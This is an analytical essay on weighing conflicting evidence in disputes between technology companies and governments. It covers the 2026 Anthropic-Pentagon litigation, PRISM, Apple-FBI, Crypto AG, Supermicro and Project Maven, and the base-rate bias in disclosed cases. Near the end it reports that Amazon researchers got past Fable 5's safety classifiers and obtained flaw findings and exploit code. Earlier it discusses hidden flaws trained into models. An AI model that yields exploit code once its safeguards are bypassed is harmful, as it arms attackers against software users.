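Mixing the grade for a source with the grade for her report can make readers count the same fact twice. Suppose a source's record gives her reports a likelihood ratio of 3, which moves an observer from 50% to 75%. If the grading officer also marks a report "probably true" only because she sent it, a reader may treat that mark as new evidence, multiply the odds by 3 again and arrive at 90%.

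### How officers use the code

Samet (1975), in *Subjective Interpretation of Reliability and Accuracy Scales for Evaluating Military Intelligence*, tested the code on 37 US Army captains who had nearly finished an intelligence course. Ten of them treated the letter and the number as unrelated, as the Army manual described them. The other 27 expected the two to match. If they knew only that a source was rated C, they thought the most likely number was 3.

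Officers in the field had done much the same. Baker, McKendry and Mace reported in 1968 on an Army exercise in which 87% of the graded reports had matching grades, such as A1, B2 or C3, and 74% were B2. Some matching is legitimate, because reliable sources usually send true reports. But when three reports in four carry the same grade, it hardly helps in choosing between them. Irwin and Mandel suggested in *Improving information evaluation for intelligence production* (2019) that officers like B2 because it lets them present a report as valuable without sounding overconfident.

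The captains also interpreted the labels differently. When they knew only that a source was "fairly reliable", they put the chance that its report was true anywhere from 40% to 80%, and their estimates for "possibly true" covered the same range. They agreed much more on how the grades ranked. Two officers could therefore agree that one report was better than another but disagree about whether it was good enough to act on.

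When the letter grading the source and the number grading the information conflicted, most captains followed the number. Samet gave them 100 pairs of reports, each predicting an attack on a different camp, in which one report had the better source and the other had the better information. They chose the report with the better information 72% of the time, and 78% of the time when they repeated the test two weeks later. On average, they rated a confirmed report from an unreliable source 75% likely to be true, and an improbable report from a completely reliable source 38% likely. Later experiments with working analysts have not consistently found this preference for the number.

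Samet's figures may make the code look better than it is, because he excluded 12 of the 49 officers who completed both sessions for giving some incoherent answers. On the other hand, 16 of the remaining 37 had never used the code before the course, and experienced officers remembered its definitions better.

Samet proposed replacing both grades with one number, the probability that the report is true, based on all available evidence, including the source's measured record. Twenty-one of his captains favoured a single scale and 16 did not. Irwin and Mandel argue that the standard methods hide an analyst's subjective judgement instead of guiding it, and they would replace rigid all-purpose scales with flexible guidelines suited to the context.

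The proposals conflict. A single probability can be checked later against what happened, but it does not show whether the analyst trusted the source or the claim. An outside observer isn't bound by a standard form and can write down the reasons for trusting or doubting each before settling on a number. The observer will need those reasons when a new document undermines one of them.

### What a false statement costs in each channel

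A letter grade requires a track record, and in a new dispute the speaker may not have one. The channel the speaker uses can partly substitute for one, because it affects what they stand to lose by saying something false. This ranking orders channels by the size of that potential loss, from smallest to largest.

| Channel | What a false statement can cost | What weakens the penalty |
|---|---|---|
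| Social-media post | Embarrassment for a few days | The author can delete it or call it rhetoric |
| Spokesperson | The employer's standing with reporters | Spokespeople repeat what colleagues tell them |
| Unnamed official | The reporter's trust, and perhaps a job if the leak was unauthorised | The public never learns whom to blame |
| Company blog | Customers, regulators and rivals can quote it back for years | The company chooses the subject and the wording |
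| Securities filing | Investors' lawsuits, fines and, for deliberate fraud, prison | Companies lose little by listing too many risks |
| Sworn declaration | Prosecution for perjury and the judge's distrust | An honest witness can be wrong or answer narrowly |
| Internal record produced in court | Bad decisions by colleagues who relied on it | Officials sometimes write for a future judge |
| Judicial finding | Reversal on appeal and a damaged reputation | Judges depend on the evidence the parties supply |

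The order is rough. An unnamed official who contradicts the employer's line risks more than a spokesperson does, but one who leaks on instructions risks less. Risk to the source also does not fully explain why the top two kinds of evidence rank highest. An internal email is good evidence mainly because its author was not trying to persuade the public, and a judge's finding is good evidence mainly because the judge has no stake in the dispute.

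A claim's reliability depends on the kind of statement as well as the channel. Anthropic submitted a sworn estimate that the full set of government measures would cut its defence-related revenue by 50% to 100%. Perjury law is a weak check on such a wide forecast, because a witness who guesses badly has not lied. The witness would take a much greater risk by swearing to a false date for a meeting.

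Defense Secretary Hegseth's 27 February post on X is an exception among the lowest-graded sources. It said that no contractor doing business with the military could conduct "any commercial activity" with Anthropic. S&P Global's *Judge signals skepticism of Anthropic blacklisting by Pentagon* reports that a government lawyer, Eric Hamilton, later told Judge Lin that the post had no legal effect. Anthropic's lawyer answered that this concession had come 25 days after the post. The post was poor evidence about Anthropic or what the law required, but excellent evidence of what Hegseth wanted contractors to believe that afternoon, because he wrote it himself and it later embarrassed the lawyers defending him.

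Two courts, both at the top of the scale, reached different conclusions about Anthropic. In April the appeals judges in Washington wrote that the impetus for the administration's action was Anthropic's refusal of the Pentagon's terms, according to the text of their order on The Volokh Conspiracy (2026), a blog written mostly by law professors. In August Judge Lin found that the administration had acted because of Anthropic's public criticism. The courts applied different statutes, which explains part of the gap, but they cannot both be right about the main motive.

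Even a fact that a ruling calls "undisputed" is not necessarily true. Judge Lin decided the case without a trial, on facts that the other side had not contested with evidence. A party may leave a claim uncontested because it is true, because it does not matter legally, or because the rebuttal is classified.

Internal records can also be weak evidence. The government's whole written rationale for the designation was a four-page memo that Emil Michael, the Pentagon's negotiator, completed on 2 March, three days after Hegseth announced the decision on X. A memo written to support an already public decision is closer to a press statement than to a private email. The government later backed away from the memo's central technical claim.

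### Reading a denial

Denials are often narrower than the headlines about them. A reader should work out what the speaker denies, how the speaker would know, what period the denial covers, and which related claims the speaker does not address.

In April, Anthropic told the Washington appeals court that once the Pentagon had deployed its technology, the company had no visibility into it, no technical ability to interfere with it and no "kill switch", as Axios reported in *Anthropic: No "kill switch" for AI in classified settings* (2026). The denial covers the period after deployment, not whether a developer could train a hidden flaw into a model before handing it over. Anthropic responded to that concern by saying that the Pentagon can test models first, but this depends on testers noticing such a flaw.

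The government's lawyers ended up relying on the same gap in Anthropic's denial. Their briefs to Judge Lin stopped claiming that Anthropic could disrupt a model in use, and argued that a new version might contain a change that was hard to detect. They also conceded that Anthropic's technology was no riskier than any other "black box" model. The gap was real, but every developer has it, so leaving a claim unanswered is not the same as admitting it.

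The argument over an "approval role" shows how two people can contradict each other without either lying. Michael wrote in his memo that Anthropic had demanded such a role in the military's operational decisions. Sarah Heck, Anthropic's head of policy, denied in a sworn declaration that "I or any other Anthropic employee" had said the company wanted one, according to AIChief, a website that summarised the filing. Michael then swore that Anthropic's leaders had said in December 2025 that the Pentagon would have to call them in real time for an exception to one of the company's usage limits.

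Heck denied that Anthropic wanted a say in operations, but in that sentence she did not deny that the Pentagon would need permission to go beyond the contract. Michael described a request for such permission and called it a say in operations. They mostly disagree about what to call the same arrangement.

Heck could also vouch more reliably for what she said herself than for what every colleague said in every meeting. Michael made this point on X, writing that she had attended only 20 minutes of four months of talks. *Anthropic vs DoW 6*, a commentary on the forum LessWrong that sides with the company, quotes his post and compares it with his later testimony. On X he claimed that 15 witnesses had heard Amodei say he would consider an exception for an incoming missile attack. He did not mention the missile in his sworn account. When someone claims less under oath than in public, the stronger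 public version deserves less belief, although Michael could fairly answer that nobody had yet cross-examined Anthropic's witnesses either.

### Several reports, one source

In the Admiralty code, "confirmed by other sources" is the easiest grade to give wrongly. Samet asked what an officer should do when a few sources confirm one another by reporting the same highly improbable item. If they all heard it from one person, they have confirmed only that this person said it.

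A reader can often detect circular reporting by following each article's attribution back until it reaches someone who saw the event or a document. When articles do not name their sources, a shared unusual phrase, rounded figure or mistake can suggest that they have a common origin.

A newspaper's owner may also have a stake in a dispute. Jeff Bezos owns the Washington Post and founded Amazon, where he remains one of the largest shareholders. Amazon's warning to officials preceded the June export order. If the Post published a favourable account of Amazon's part, a reader should first check whom the reporter cited. If the source is an Amazon employee, the employee's stake matters more than the owner's, and if it is a document that anyone can read, ownership hardly matters.

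An owner's influence would be hardest to see in the stories a paper does not run, so it is better to compare the Post's coverage with that of outlets that have no tie to Amazon. An article in the Post that damaged Amazon would be somewhat stronger evidence than the same article elsewhere, just as an objection from a supporter is stronger evidence than the same objection from an opponent. Ownership alone is not evidence that a particular story is false.

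### Tracing the email of 4 March

On Friday 20 March, Anthropic filed two sworn declarations in San Francisco, one from Heck and one from Thiyagu Ramasamy, its head of public-sector work. News of the filing spread as a claim that the Pentagon had told Anthropic a deal was close. Accounts disagreed about whether the Pentagon said this before or after deciding that the company was a security risk.

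Claw Times, a news website, dated the message to one week before the designation and credited the technology site TechCrunch. A web article titled *Pentagon and Anthropic Were 'Nearly Aligned' Before Ban, Court Filing Reveals* also put the message before the designation, and dated the ban to an executive order of 15 March. AIChief and the law firm Taft, in *Federal Court Enjoins Trump Administration's Anthropic Ban for Government Contractors*, both put the message one day after the designation. *Anthropic vs DoW 6* quotes the reporter Roger Parloff, who wrote that the message came "just hours before" the designation.

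The claim in Claw Times traces back to TechCrunch's *New court filing reveals Pentagon told Anthropic the two sides were nearly aligned*, whose headline goes on to place the message "a week after" President Trump had declared the relationship over. By the time the claim reached Claw Times, "after" had become "before", and Trump's announcement had become the formal designation. Both articles that put the message before the ban also use the phrase "nearly aligned" from TechCrunch's headline, so they are probably two misreadings of the same report rather than independent sources.

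TechCrunch was describing court papers, so the next source to check is the filing, which includes an email from Michael to Amodei. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California quotes the email in its August order and dates it to the morning of 4 March. Michael wrote, "I think we are very close here," but did not use the words "nearly aligned" in the email.

With the date settled, the disagreement turns out to be mostly about what counts as the decision.

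| Date in 2026 | Event | Position of the email |
|---|---|---|
| 27 February | Trump and Hegseth announce the ban and the designation online | Five days after |
| 2 March | Michael completes his memo on the risk | Two days after |
| 3 March | Hegseth makes the formal determination | One day after |
| 4 March | Anthropic receives Hegseth's letter | Same day |
| 5 March | Bloomberg reports the finding and Amodei promises to sue | One day before |

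AIChief and Taft counted from the formal determination and were right. TechCrunch counted from Trump's post and rounded five days up to a week. Parloff was right if he meant when Anthropic learned of the letter, and if the letter arrived later that day. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Vows Legal Fight Against Pentagon Sanction in AI Feud* (2026) confirms from Amodei's blog post that officials notified the company on that Wednesday, but does not give the hour. "One week before" is wrong on any reading, and the executive order of 15 March does not match the court's account, in which Trump gave his directive on Truth Social on 27 February.

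The obscure AIChief got the date right, while Claw Times got it wrong even though it cited a better-known publication. Neither a website's appearance nor the publication it cited would have helped readers tell which date was correct.

The government never disputed that Michael sent the email, but it disputed what the email meant. Michael swore that Anthropic had not accepted the terms the Pentagon required, however close the two sides had come. He added that continuing to talk did not undermine the designation, which the department could revise if Anthropic gave it reason to. The government's lawyers argued that the email supported their case, because officials who wanted to punish Anthropic for its public statements would not have kept negotiating after it made them.

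There is a reasonable case for this. Michael's memo had treated the contract dispute as part of the risk, so a better contract might have reduced that risk. The Pentagon still needed Claude for a transition of up to six months. Negotiators also write "very close" when they want the other side to give up the last point, and Michael added that he was running out of time.

Judge Lin was not persuaded. She concluded that officials had been negotiating privately while punishing the company publicly, and that they might well have made a quiet deal once the punishment was over. She also noted the government's lawyers had argued that Anthropic could secretly alter a model whatever the contract allowed, in which case no change to the contract's wording would have made the company safe. Her point is strong against the government's position in court, but it is weaker evidence of what Michael thought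 on 4 March, because the lawyers may have developed that argument later.

The email shows that talks were continuing the day after the formal determination, and that Michael, the under secretary who had just called Anthropic an unacceptable risk, was still trying to buy from it. In the text quoted in *Anthropic vs DoW 6*, the only change he still required was to replace "only as permitted under" with "in accordance with". Suppose an official who feared sabotage would send such an email 20% of the time, hoping that a contract would solve the problem, and an official without that fear would send it 60% of the time. The likelihood ratio is 3, which moves an observer from 50% to 75% confidence that Michael did not fear sabotage.

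That figure applies only to Michael. Hegseth made the determination, and the email is not evidence of what he believed or whether he knew how close the talks were. It cannot show that the Pentagon changed its mind after nearly agreeing, because the determination came first, and it does not prove that the parties would have signed. Michael wrote it while bargaining, so it was not a statement against interest, even though it later hurt his side.

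On the day of the email, the news site The Information published an internal message in which Amodei accused the Pentagon and OpenAI of "straight up lies". Anthropic sued on 9 March, and hours later Michael said he saw little chance of a deal, according to Bloomberg's *Pentagon Official Sees Little Chance to Revive Anthropic AI Deal* (2026). We can't tell from the filing whether the two sides would have settled the last phrase without the leak and the lawsuit.

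## Disputes that observers misread

Leaks, court releases and official inquiries eventually showed outsiders more about the five older disputes below than the parties had told them. Each dispute involved a technology company and at least one government's spies, soldiers or police. Only Project Maven concerned AI, but in all five the public had to judge statements it could not check.

### PRISM, 2013

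On 6 June 2013 the Washington Post and the Guardian revealed PRISM, a surveillance programme of the US National Security Agency (NSA), using documents that the contractor Edward Snowden had leaked. An NSA slide described collection "directly from the servers" of nine companies, including Microsoft, Yahoo, Google, Facebook and Apple. The Post wrote that the companies "participate knowingly". The Guardian wrote that the NSA could "directly and unilaterally seize" messages from their servers, according to a later critique of the coverage, *How did mainstream media get the NSA PRISM story so hopelessly wrong?*

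The companies issued similar denials. Apple said it had "never heard of PRISM" and gave no agency "direct access to our servers", as Elmer-DeWitt (2013) reported in *Apple denies feeding customer secrets to a U.S. spy agency*. In *What the ...?*, Google's chief executive and top lawyer, Page and Drummond (2013), denied giving any government direct access or a "back door" and said Google handed over user data "only in accordance with the law".

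Many readers thought that either the companies were lying or the NSA had broken in without their knowledge. One executive raised the second possibility, telling the Guardian that if it was happening, "they are doing it without our knowledge" (Common Dreams republished the article). The companies were all answering the same accusation, whose key words came from the NSA's own slide, so their similar wording could look like coordination even if there was none.

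The Post cut "participate knowingly" within hours and added that the slide's author might have been imprecise, according to The Next Web's *WaPost backtracks on claim tech companies ‘participate knowingly’ in PRISM data collection* (2013). The next day, Claire Cain Miller's *Tech Companies Concede to Surveillance Program* (New York Times, 2013) described an arrangement that fitted both accounts. People briefed on the talks told Miller the government had in effect asked companies to build a locked mailbox and give it the key. Company lawyers reviewed each order, staff left the data in the box, and officials collected it.

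The misreading recurred after a hearing in March 2014, where the NSA's general counsel, Rajesh De, agreed that the companies had given their "full knowledge and assistance". PBS's *U.S. tech companies had full knowledge of NSA spying, agency’s lawyer says* (2014) also quotes him calling PRISM an "internal government term", which explains how a company could comply for years without hearing the name. The Guardian reported that De had contradicted the companies, then withdrew the claim on 20 March. Techdirt's *Don't Fall For Misleading Story Being Spread By NSA* (2014) pointed out that the companies had denied giving the NSA direct access but had never denied receiving orders.

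The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, an independent federal agency, published the official account in July 2014 in its *Report on the Surveillance Program Operated Pursuant to Section 702*. Section 702, the law behind PRISM, covers foreigners whom officials reasonably believe to be abroad. A secret court approves the general procedures but not each target. Officials then serve a company with a directive and send it a "selector", such as an email address, and the company must hand over all messages to or from that address until officials withdraw the selector. Officials may not use keywords or people's names as selectors. The government estimated that it had 89,138 targets in 2013.

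The companies were therefore right that the NSA could not freely search their servers, but they were supplying a great deal of private correspondence, as the press had reported. The board's account also has limits. The intelligence agencies reviewed a draft for classified material, though the board said this did not change its substantive analysis, and the government never declassified the companies' names.

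Yahoo had fought its orders but could not say so. The U.S. Department of Justice summarized the dispute when it released court papers in September 2014. Yahoo refused to obey directives under an earlier version of the law, lost in the secret court on 25 April 2008, and lost again on appeal that August. Its lawyers wrote in ZwillGen's *Highlights from the Newly Declassified FISCR Documents* (2014) that the government asked for fines of at least $250,000 a day, doubling each week. Four weeks of defiance would have cost about $26 million, and eight weeks about $446 million. The lawyers were originally told to stay silent for 25 years. Their account makes them and their client look good, but the official summary confirms the refusal and both defeats.

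Useful signs were available on the day the story broke. The 2008 law, which compelled companies to help, was public. The appeal court had published a redacted version of its Yahoo ruling in January 2009, which showed that a company had resisted and lost. In its denial, Google said it gave data only as the law required, which meant it did give data.

### Apple and the FBI, 2016

On 2 December 2015 a terrorist attack in San Bernardino, California, killed 14 people. The FBI seized the iPhone of one of the suspected attackers, Syed Rizwan Farook, but the phone had security settings that could erase its data after ten wrong passcodes. On 9 February 2016 the FBI's director, James Comey, told a Senate committee that the bureau could not get in. A week later prosecutors obtained a court order requiring Apple to help, which Apple asked the court to cancel. On 1 March Comey told a House committee that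 the bureau needed Apple's help.

The judge who signed the order had heard only the government's side. Outside the court, technical experts disputed the claim that only Apple could help the FBI open the phone, according to The Washington Times (2018). On 21 March prosecutors told the court that an outside party had shown the FBI a possible method for unlocking it, and within a week the FBI had done so. People who had accepted the FBI's claim now knew they had been wrong, while many who had doubted it concluded that the FBI had been able to open the phone all along.

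The inspector general's inquiry began because Amy Hess, a senior FBI official, had feared much the same thing. *A Special Inquiry Regarding the Accuracy of FBI Statements* (2018), by the Justice Department's Office of the Inspector General, found no evidence that the bureau could open the phone when Comey testified. His testimony and the court filings were accurate when made, but officials had based them on the false assumption that their technical staff had tried everything.

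One FBI unit broke into devices for criminal cases, and another did so for national security. The head of the criminal unit left the search for a way into the phone to a senior engineer. The engineer told him he had checked with "everybody", but nobody kept a list of who had been asked. The unit did not ask its partners to consult their outside vendors. It also told partners that prosecutors would use the phone's contents in court, which may have led the partners to leave out classified methods.

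The head of the national security unit knew a vendor who was almost 90% of the way to a solution. He believed policy barred using his tools in criminal cases, so he did nothing until a managers' meeting on 11 February, when a colleague asked whether anyone had "any kind of solution". He then asked the vendor to put the project first, and the vendor demonstrated a working method on 20 March. The head of the criminal unit admitted to investigators that he had been frustrated because the case against Apple could no longer go forward. The head of the national security unit described him as "definitely not happy".

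The inspector general looked for concealment and found none. That does not support the headline the Electronic Privacy Information Center, a campaign group, gave its summary, *FBI Concealed Crypto Capabilities* (2018). The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF, 2018), another campaign group, was more careful, saying the findings supported its suspicion that the FBI cared more about a legal precedent than about this phone. Hess did call the phone the "poster child" for the bureau's wider problem with encryption, and the inspector general thought the criminal unit's chief may not have wanted to explore every solution. That is fair evidence about one manager's motive but much weaker evidence about Comey's, because the people briefing him believed the search had been thorough.

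After reading a draft of the inspector general's report, the FBI disputed one point. It said the vendor had developed the method unprompted, which would mean that the bureau's poor communication had caused no delay. It did not identify its source. The inspector general gave more weight to the testimony of the manager who dealt with that vendor, which two colleagues' accounts supported.

Comey's claim that the FBI needed Apple should have made people cautious in February 2016. He could know what the FBI had, but he also had to know what every vendor and independent researcher could do, and no one could have told him that reliably.

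### Crypto AG

Crypto AG, a Swiss company, sold encryption machines to more than 120 countries and for decades denied rigging them for Western spies. Its customers included Iran, India, Pakistan, Latin American military governments and the Vatican. Most kept buying, so they evidently believed the company or thought the risk acceptable. The Soviet Union and China never bought from it.

In *‘The intelligence coup of the century’*, the Washington Post reporter Greg Miller (2020) revealed that the CIA and the BND, West Germany's foreign intelligence service, had secretly owned Crypto AG. From 1970 they controlled the company's hiring, sales targets and the design of its encryption machines, which they weakened so that they could read customers' messages. At times in the 1980s, those messages made up roughly 40% of the foreign diplomatic traffic that the NSA decoded. The BND left in the early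 1990s, and the CIA kept the company until 2018.

Miller relied on a 96-page internal CIA history completed in 2004 and an oral history that German officials compiled in 2008. The source allowed the Post to publish only excerpts, and both agencies declined to comment, but American and German officials did not dispute that the documents were authentic. Swiss investigators then confirmed the main point. The Swiss parliament's Control Delegation (2020) found that Swiss intelligence had known since 1993, while the government learned only in late 2019, according to SecurityWeek. The Swiss Federal Council (2021) replied that the company had passed into joint American and German ownership in the 1970s.

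There had been plenty of signs of the rigging. Documents released in the 1970s contained incriminating correspondence between Crypto AG's founder and an NSA pioneer. Careless remarks by President Reagan and other officials tipped off some targets. Iran's arrest of a company salesman in 1992 drew wide publicity. In *Crypto AG Was Owned by the CIA*, the cryptographer Bruce Schneier (2020) wrote that specialists had long known about the rigging and that only the documents behind the exposure were new.

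The Iranian arrest could have misled an observer the other way. The salesman did not know that his machines were rigged, so he could have sincerely denied it under any questioning. His denial would have shown only that he had not been told. The company's ownership was a better test, because an innocent company could have disclosed it. Liechtenstein's secrecy laws hid the shareholders' names. Plenty of honest businesses value that privacy, but a company that needed governments to trust its machines had an unusually strong reason to give it up.

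The Crypto AG case also shows that observers cannot rely on opponents to expose each other. The company and the intelligence agencies shared a secret, and even within Switzerland the officials who knew it did not tell their ministers.

### Supermicro, 2018

In October 2018 Bloomberg Businessweek reported that Chinese agents had hidden spy chips the size of a grain of rice on server boards from Supermicro, a California manufacturer. It said Amazon found the chips while considering buying another company, and that Apple found them too. Bloomberg cited 17 sources, according to MacRumors' *Supermicro CEO Joins Cook in Calling for Bloomberg to Retract Supply Chain* (2018).

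The companies went beyond a general denial. In a statement that Bloomberg Businessweek published in full, Amazon denied that its cloud division had known of malicious chips when it bought the company in question, or had worked with the FBI to investigate them. Apple demanded a retraction. The US Department of Homeland Security, Britain's cybersecurity agency and a senior NSA adviser also questioned the story.

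Investors initially believed Bloomberg's report. Supermicro's share price fell 42%, from $21.40 before publication to a low of $12.46 (The Register, 2018). Other observers soon reached the opposite conclusion. Techdirt's *Apple Demands Retraction Of Bloomberg's Big 'Chip Infiltration' Story* described the denials as far stronger than usual.

No later document has settled whether Bloomberg's claims were true. In December 2018 Fortune (2018) reported that an audit had found no malicious hardware, and that no news outlet or security researcher had independently confirmed the claims. Bloomberg stood by the story in a February 2021 sequel and added new allegations. Hackett (2021), in *Bloomberg’s ‘big hack’ sequel only raises more questions*, was unconvinced. Supermicro (2021) rejected the new article and quoted the NSA's answer that it "cannot confirm that this incident" ever occurred. The original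 claim was still unproved and no altered board had been shown publicly, but an audit can clear only the boards it examines.

The best evidence against the story in 2018 was that no one produced the board. If two large companies have found a physical object, a photograph of it, a test report, or an engineer willing to describe it by name should eventually appear. The number of sources mattered less than it seemed to, because they may not have been independent. If 17 independent sources each had a likelihood ratio of only 1.5, together they would raise even odds to about 985 to 1. If all 17 were repeating three original informants, the odds would be 3.4 to 1, a probability of 77%.

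The denials are stronger evidence if the people who wrote them would have known whether the story was true. Suppose Apple would issue a denial this detailed 60% of the time if the story were false, and 5% of the time if it were true. The denial would then lower the 77% probability that the story is true to 22%. But if Apple's security staff might have kept a secret investigation from its executives, the 5% could be 20%, and the probability would fall only to 53%.

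In a 2021 passage quoted on Slashdot, Bloomberg reported that three former US officials said nobody had told Supermicro about an FBI counterintelligence investigation. If so, Supermicro's denial could be sincere and still wrong. This explanation is much weaker for Amazon's and Apple's denials, because Bloomberg reported that they had found the chips themselves.

### Google and Project Maven, 2018

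Project Maven was a Pentagon programme that used AI to help drone operators recognise what their cameras recorded. Google worked on it through a contractor, ECS Federal, and many employees learned of Google's involvement only from the press in 2018. At a staff meeting, Diane Greene, who ran Google's cloud business, said the contract was "only" for $9 million.

Employees who accepted that figure could think of Maven as a small experiment, although many objected to the work whatever the contract was worth. On 31 May The Intercept (2018) published internal emails from September 2017 that gave much larger figures. In the text that Boing Boing (2018) reproduced, Google executive Aileen Black wrote that the whole deal was worth $25 million to $30 million, with "$15M to Google over the next 18 months". She expected spending to grow to $250 million a year. On 1 June Google told staff that it would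 not renew the contract.

The emails showed that Greene's figure left out what interested her colleagues most, but not quite that it was false. Fifteen million dollars over 18 months is $10 million a year, so she may have been describing roughly the first year's revenue. Black's larger number is also ambiguous. She wrote that "spend is budgeted at 250 M per year", which The Intercept took as Google's expected revenue, but it could mean the Pentagon's spending on the whole programme, of which Google would get a share. Sales staff also tend to be optimistic about deals they are promoting internally.

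Engadget's *Google's military AI drone program may be more lucrative than it said* (2018) initially misattributed the leaked $250 million email to Fei-Fei Li, a prominent AI researcher at Google, and later corrected the attribution to Black. Li had written a different message, warning colleagues what might happen if the media took up the theme that Google was "secretly building AI weapons".

Before the emails came out, employees could have asked what period the $9 million covered and whether the contract could grow. The Pentagon also publicly gave Maven another $100 million about a month after news of Google's involvement broke. That did not show how much Google would receive, but it made it less likely that the project was small and self-contained.

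Some readers then took Google's withdrawal to mean more than it did. When the contract ended in March 2019, The Intercept (2019) reported that Google had never fully renounced work with the Defense Department. Google's senior vice president Kent Walker told staff that an internal ethics review had approved the vendor that would take over the work.

### Four kinds of error

| Error | Where it appeared | What observers overlooked |
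|---|---|---|
| Believing the company | Crypto AG's customers; Google staff who took $9 million as the full size of the deal | Who owned the company; what period the figure covered |
| Believing the state | People who accepted that only Apple could help; reporters who read the NSA slide literally | How the official or author could know |
| Assuming that one side must be lying | PRISM in 2013 and again in 2014; the FBI after it opened the phone | That both statements could be accurate |
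| Treating a legally bound silence as consent | Yahoo's place on the list of PRISM companies | That the law forbade Yahoo to mention its resistance |

The NSA slide is an awkward example because secret internal records normally deserve more trust than press releases. Its author had no reason to deceive the public, but also had no need to describe the technical details precisely to colleagues. A leaked document can reliably show what an agency was doing and still be inaccurate about how.

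Observers who believe a company or a government often make the same mistake of treating an organisation as one well-informed person. Comey did not know what a manager several levels below him knew about a vendor, and Crypto AG's salesman did not know what he was selling. When Google and Facebook denied knowledge of the programme, a spokesman might have been honestly uninformed, because the staff who handled secret orders could not always discuss them with colleagues.

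Two statements conflict only if they concern the same thing at the same time, and observers who assume that one side is lying have usually not checked this. In the PRISM case, the companies used "access" to mean free use of their servers, while many readers took it to mean a steady supply of data. In the San Bernardino case, the FBI could not open the phone on 9 February but could by late March.

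Leaving out an explanation also prevents an observer from learning that it is true, because under Bayes' rule a probability that starts at zero stays there whatever evidence comes out. Suppose an observer of PRISM had given 40% to "the companies are lying", 40% to "the newspapers are wrong", and 20% to "both are describing the same arrangement loosely". Suppose also that companies would choose the narrow phrase "direct access" 20% of the time under each of the first two explanations and 90% of the time under the third. Reading the denials would then have raised the third explanation from 20% to 53%. An observer who had considered only the first two would have learned nothing from the phrase, because it was equally likely under both.

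Observers can infer even less from silence under a gag order than from silence under a no-comment rule, because a company that fights must keep as quiet as one that cooperates eagerly. The silence is equally weak evidence that a company is secretly resisting. Miller reported in June 2013 that Twitter had declined to make the government's requests easier to fulfil, while Facebook had built a system for them. The law required companies to hand over the data but not to make the process convenient. Once a gag lifts, observers can learn more from a company's silence. Yahoo's lawyers worked for about a year to have their papers released, and a company with nothing creditable to reveal would have had less reason to make the effort.

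### Why these cases give no base rate

In the Crypto AG case the company deceived its customers, in PRISM the companies' denials were literally accurate, and in the Apple case the government's testimony was accurate but careless. Even a few dozen more such cases might not show how often each kind of party tells the truth.

Outsiders can count only the disputes whose records came out, and those are not a random sample. Edward Snowden leaked the PRISM slides because he objected to the surveillance. Amy Hess reported her own bureau, the FBI, because she suspected something improper. Someone gave the CIA's history of Crypto AG to the press, and Greg Miller of The Washington Post called it exceedingly rare to see an internal account of a whole covert operation. If people mostly leak when they think something is wrong, the public will learn about more deceptions than honest denials.

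Suppose the denial was true in 80 of 100 disputes and false in the other 20. If the records emerged in 40% of the cases with false denials but only 5% of those with true ones, the public would know of 8 false denials and 4 true ones. A historian would conclude that two in three denials were false, when only one in five was.

The bias could also run the other way. Yahoo wanted its papers released because they made it look good, but a company with embarrassing papers would want them sealed. Suppose there were 170 disputes, with 160 false denials and 10 true ones, and the records emerged in 5% of the false cases and 40% of the true ones. The public would again know of 8 false denials and 4 true ones, but 94% of all the denials would be false. The 12 known cases fit a false-denial rate of either 20% or 94%, and they cannot show which is closer to the truth.

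The hidden part of a dispute can be surprisingly large. The law professor Laura Donohue found that the public could read only six opinions of the secret surveillance courts from 1978 to 2012. By early 2021 it could read 88. Anyone who generalised from the first six was describing only what the courts and the government had chosen to release.

A large official count does not necessarily help either. Claire Cain Miller reported in *Secret Court Ruling Put Tech Companies in Data Bind* (2013) that the surveillance court rejected only two of 8,591 government applications between 2008 and 2012. That figure measures how often the court refused applications, not how often they were sound. It doesn't count the applications that officials changed before the court ruled, or the objections that companies raised afterwards. Lawyers told Miller that companies rarely went to court and often negotiated in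 private.

Delays in disclosure also distort the sample. Leaked emails undermined Greene's figure within months, and the inspector general's findings on the FBI took about two years. Yahoo's papers took six years to emerge, and the CIA had owned Crypto AG for half a century before its own history of the operation became public. A collection of recent disputes therefore mostly contains secrets that come out quickly, such as those that many employees know or a lawsuit exposes.

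This list of five cases also has a more obvious bias, because it includes only disputes that observers misread or judged too early. Disputes that the public quickly judged correctly would balance the list, but there is less to write about them.

To get a usable base rate, a researcher would have to choose the disputes before knowing how they turned out. The researcher could, for example, list every challenge that companies filed in one court in one year and follow each one, however dull, until its records opened. That list would still leave out most of the resistance Miller's lawyers described, because companies that negotiate in private never file anything.

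## The June 2026 export order on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5

The June dispute between Anthropic and the Commerce Department lasted 19 days, from the order of 12 June to the models' return on 1 July. That was too short for the kind of leak or inquiry that eventually clarified the older disputes, but outsiders can now use Lutnick's letters, a few named witnesses and a congressional hearing to check parts of each side's account.

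### From release to return

In April Anthropic gave an early version of Mythos to 12 American technology and financial companies to help them find and patch flaws in their own software before hackers could exploit them. Herrera and Nolan report that Anthropic added about 40 software companies to this programme, Project Glasswing, after consulting security agencies. On 2 June it announced 150 more members. The same day President Trump signed an executive order asking AI developers to voluntarily let the government examine their most advanced models for up to 30 days before release.

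A week later, Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which share an underlying model. Mythos 5 went only to trusted partners, while Fable 5 went on general release with classifiers, smaller AI systems that block requests that look like hacking. According to *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company set the classifiers to block many harmless requests too, so that a user who got slightly past them would probably still get nothing dangerous.

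Within two days, researchers at Amazon had found a way past the classifiers. They got Fable to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to produce code showing how to exploit one. Amazon promptly told Anthropic, according to Herrera and Nolan, and on 11 June Andy Jassy told Treasury Secretary Bessent. At least five other companies also called senior officials that evening and the next morning, Axios reported without naming them. *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (Nolan, 2026) reports that an unnamed source told Politico the government had asked Amazon for its opinion of the model. If so, Amazon's warning was partly a response to a government request.

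Lutnick's letter reached Anthropic late on Friday 12 June. Anthropic now needed a licence before it could give any foreign person access to either model, including its own foreign employees in the United States. The law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies two legal grounds for the order, a 2018 law on emerging technologies and the rule on military-intelligence uses. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality in real time, so it took both models offline for everyone. Defense One (2026), citing anonymous sources, reported that the order caused access problems even at the National Security Agency.

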